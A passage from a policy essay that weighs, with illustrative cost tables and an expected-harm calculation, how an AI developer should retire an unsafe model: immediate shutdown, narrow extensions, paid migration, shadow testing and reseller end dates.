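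The example's figure for the harm of a cut-off is invented, so it does not prove that the FAA should ban 100LL immediately. The harm from suddenly grounding air ambulances and cutting off remote villages could be far greater than 420 on the same scale. Alaska's extension would pass this test more easily than a national one.

The developer could also pay to speed up the migration. Suppose that spending 20 on engineers would let the dependent users do six months of migration work in one month. The table adds up the harm done during the delay, the remaining loss from the cut-off and any payment.

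| Option | Total cost if dependent users cause 5% of the harm | Total cost if they cause 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut everyone off now | 60 | 60 |
| Six months for everyone | 610 | 610 |
| Six months for dependent users | 40 | 430 |
| One month for dependent users, with paid migration | 35 | 100 |

Shorter extensions may capture most of the benefit, even without payment. If two months were enough to reduce the cut-off cost from 60 to 20, those months would do 10 units of harm and save 40. The other four months of a six-month extension would do 20 more units of harm and save only 10. An extension should end when another month would do more harm than it would save in cut-off cost.

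Assuming that everyone else can switch without disruption favors a fast shutdown. In the 5 percent case, the other users cause 95 units of harm a month, so giving them a month's notice is worthwhile only if it spares them more than 95 units of disruption. It might do so if the model's fault is mild.

### A small chance of a very large harm

The narrow extension looks much worse if the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Suppose that keeping it available to the dependent users creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of an attack that does 100,000 units of harm to other people. The expected harm is

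0.001 × 100,000 = 100 units a month

or 600 over six months, on top of the original 30. The extension still saves only 50.

A far smaller chance would be enough to change the answer. The narrow extension was ahead by 20 units, so the monthly probability that cancels its advantage is

20 / (6 × 100,000) = 1 in 30,000

The risk estimate for keeping the model available should count only marginal risk, which excludes attacks that another model would have made just as easy. But cutting the number of users by 95 percent does not cut the risk by 95 percent if an attacker needs only one stolen account.

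Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that there is no record of similar events, and no precise model, for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Estimates are therefore personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. In the example, an expert who put the monthly chance at 1 in 1,000 would end the extension, while one who put it at 1 in a million would allow it.

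Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a good reason not to treat 1 in 30,000 as a real threshold. It is weaker when a developer has seen its own model do something dangerous in a test, because the risk is then less speculative. The developer can also suspend the model while it investigates and restore it if the fear proves unfounded, whereas nobody can reverse a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that do little damage if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. A brief suspension usually meets that standard, but not for a customer whose patients depend on the model during the suspension.

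They also argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email filters and controls on the materials for biological weapons. Where those defences are strong, retiring an unsafe model is less urgent.

### Choosing between the options

**Longer notice** is the simplest option, but it leaves everyone exposed to the unsafe model for longer, and Kim's figures suggest that an extra month or two makes little difference. Developers can avoid much of the problem by announcing a firm end date when they release a model. Customers then have a long warning before any fault is known, and the developer can still bring the date forward in an emergency.

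Narrow extensions work best when the developer can identify the dependent users and their use does little harm. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on deployed models, reports that several vendors already have documented procedures for limiting access. An extension should have a fixed end date, a usage cap, no new users, and no tools that the customer's task does not require.

Checking the customer is often more useful than filtering the model's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the sender is marketing a product or trying to steal a password. A developer that has checked the account is more likely to know.

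Paying customers to migrate is promising when a few large ones account for most of the dependence on the old model. It shortens the period of harm, and the developer that profited from those customers bears the cost. But customers may put off moving if they expect to be paid for it. Limiting the offer to existing users and reducing it each month would weaken that incentive. Payment helps much less when a user is attached to the old model.

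Compatibility tools can translate old requests into a form that the successor accepts. About 7.5 percent of the code changes in Kim's study mentioned settings that had to change, so these tools would remove a common nuisance, but they would not recreate a fine-tuned model. Developers should let customers decide whether to use automatic translation, because a company with a certified product needs to know that the model behind it has changed.

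Customers can find deeper problems by running the successor in "shadow", which means sending it real requests while the old model still supplies the answers. *Beyond Training* includes this step in an upgrade sequence that ends with rollback, or returning to the old version if the new one fails. Rollback is a poor fallback when the old version is unsafe, so a hospital would need another, such as staff who can do the task by hand.

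**Immediate shutdown** is the right choice when the possible harm to other people is catastrophic, or when the dependent users cause much of the harm and delay would do little to reduce the losses from the cut-off. The developer should warn safety-critical customers first if it can do so without increasing the danger. The shutdown also has to cover the developer's resellers. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon Bedrock's end date for Claude 3 Haiku was 143 days after Anthropic's own. In an emergency, a gap like that could leave the unsafe model available through a reseller after the developer had shut it down.

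The options that restrict access don't work once the weights are public, but the developer can still offer a better replacement and help users move to it.

### Continuity or speed?

The best argument for keeping the old model available is that its developer may be wrong about the successor and has a financial reason to retire the old model anyway. Running fewer models saves money, and outsiders cannot easily check whether safety is the real reason for a retirement. Users know the old model's faults and may have learned to work around them, while the new one's faults will take time to appear. A sudden shutdown also breaks services for people who did nothing wrong, and it may lead customers to prefer open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. The last point is only moderately persuasive, since few projects in Kim's study changed provider after a retirement.

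The best argument for retiring an unsafe model quickly is that the people harmed by a delay often have no say in it. Users who depend on the model can describe their losses in detail, but the future victims of a fraud or a delusion don't yet know they will be harmed. Earthjustice similarly complained that the FAA's draft plan for avgas did not meaningfully discuss the health effects of continued use and ignored the consequences of missing the 2030 date. Extensions also tend to lead to further extensions, and because AI models have short lives, even one extension can cover much of the time a model would have been in use.

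The case for retiring an unsafe model quickly is stronger when the developer has good evidence that the successor is safer. Concerns about continuity then justify helping users who cannot migrate, and perhaps giving them a short extension, but not keeping the model open to everyone else. If tests show that the successor is no safer, the developer has no safety reason to hurry, and an ordinary notice period is enough.
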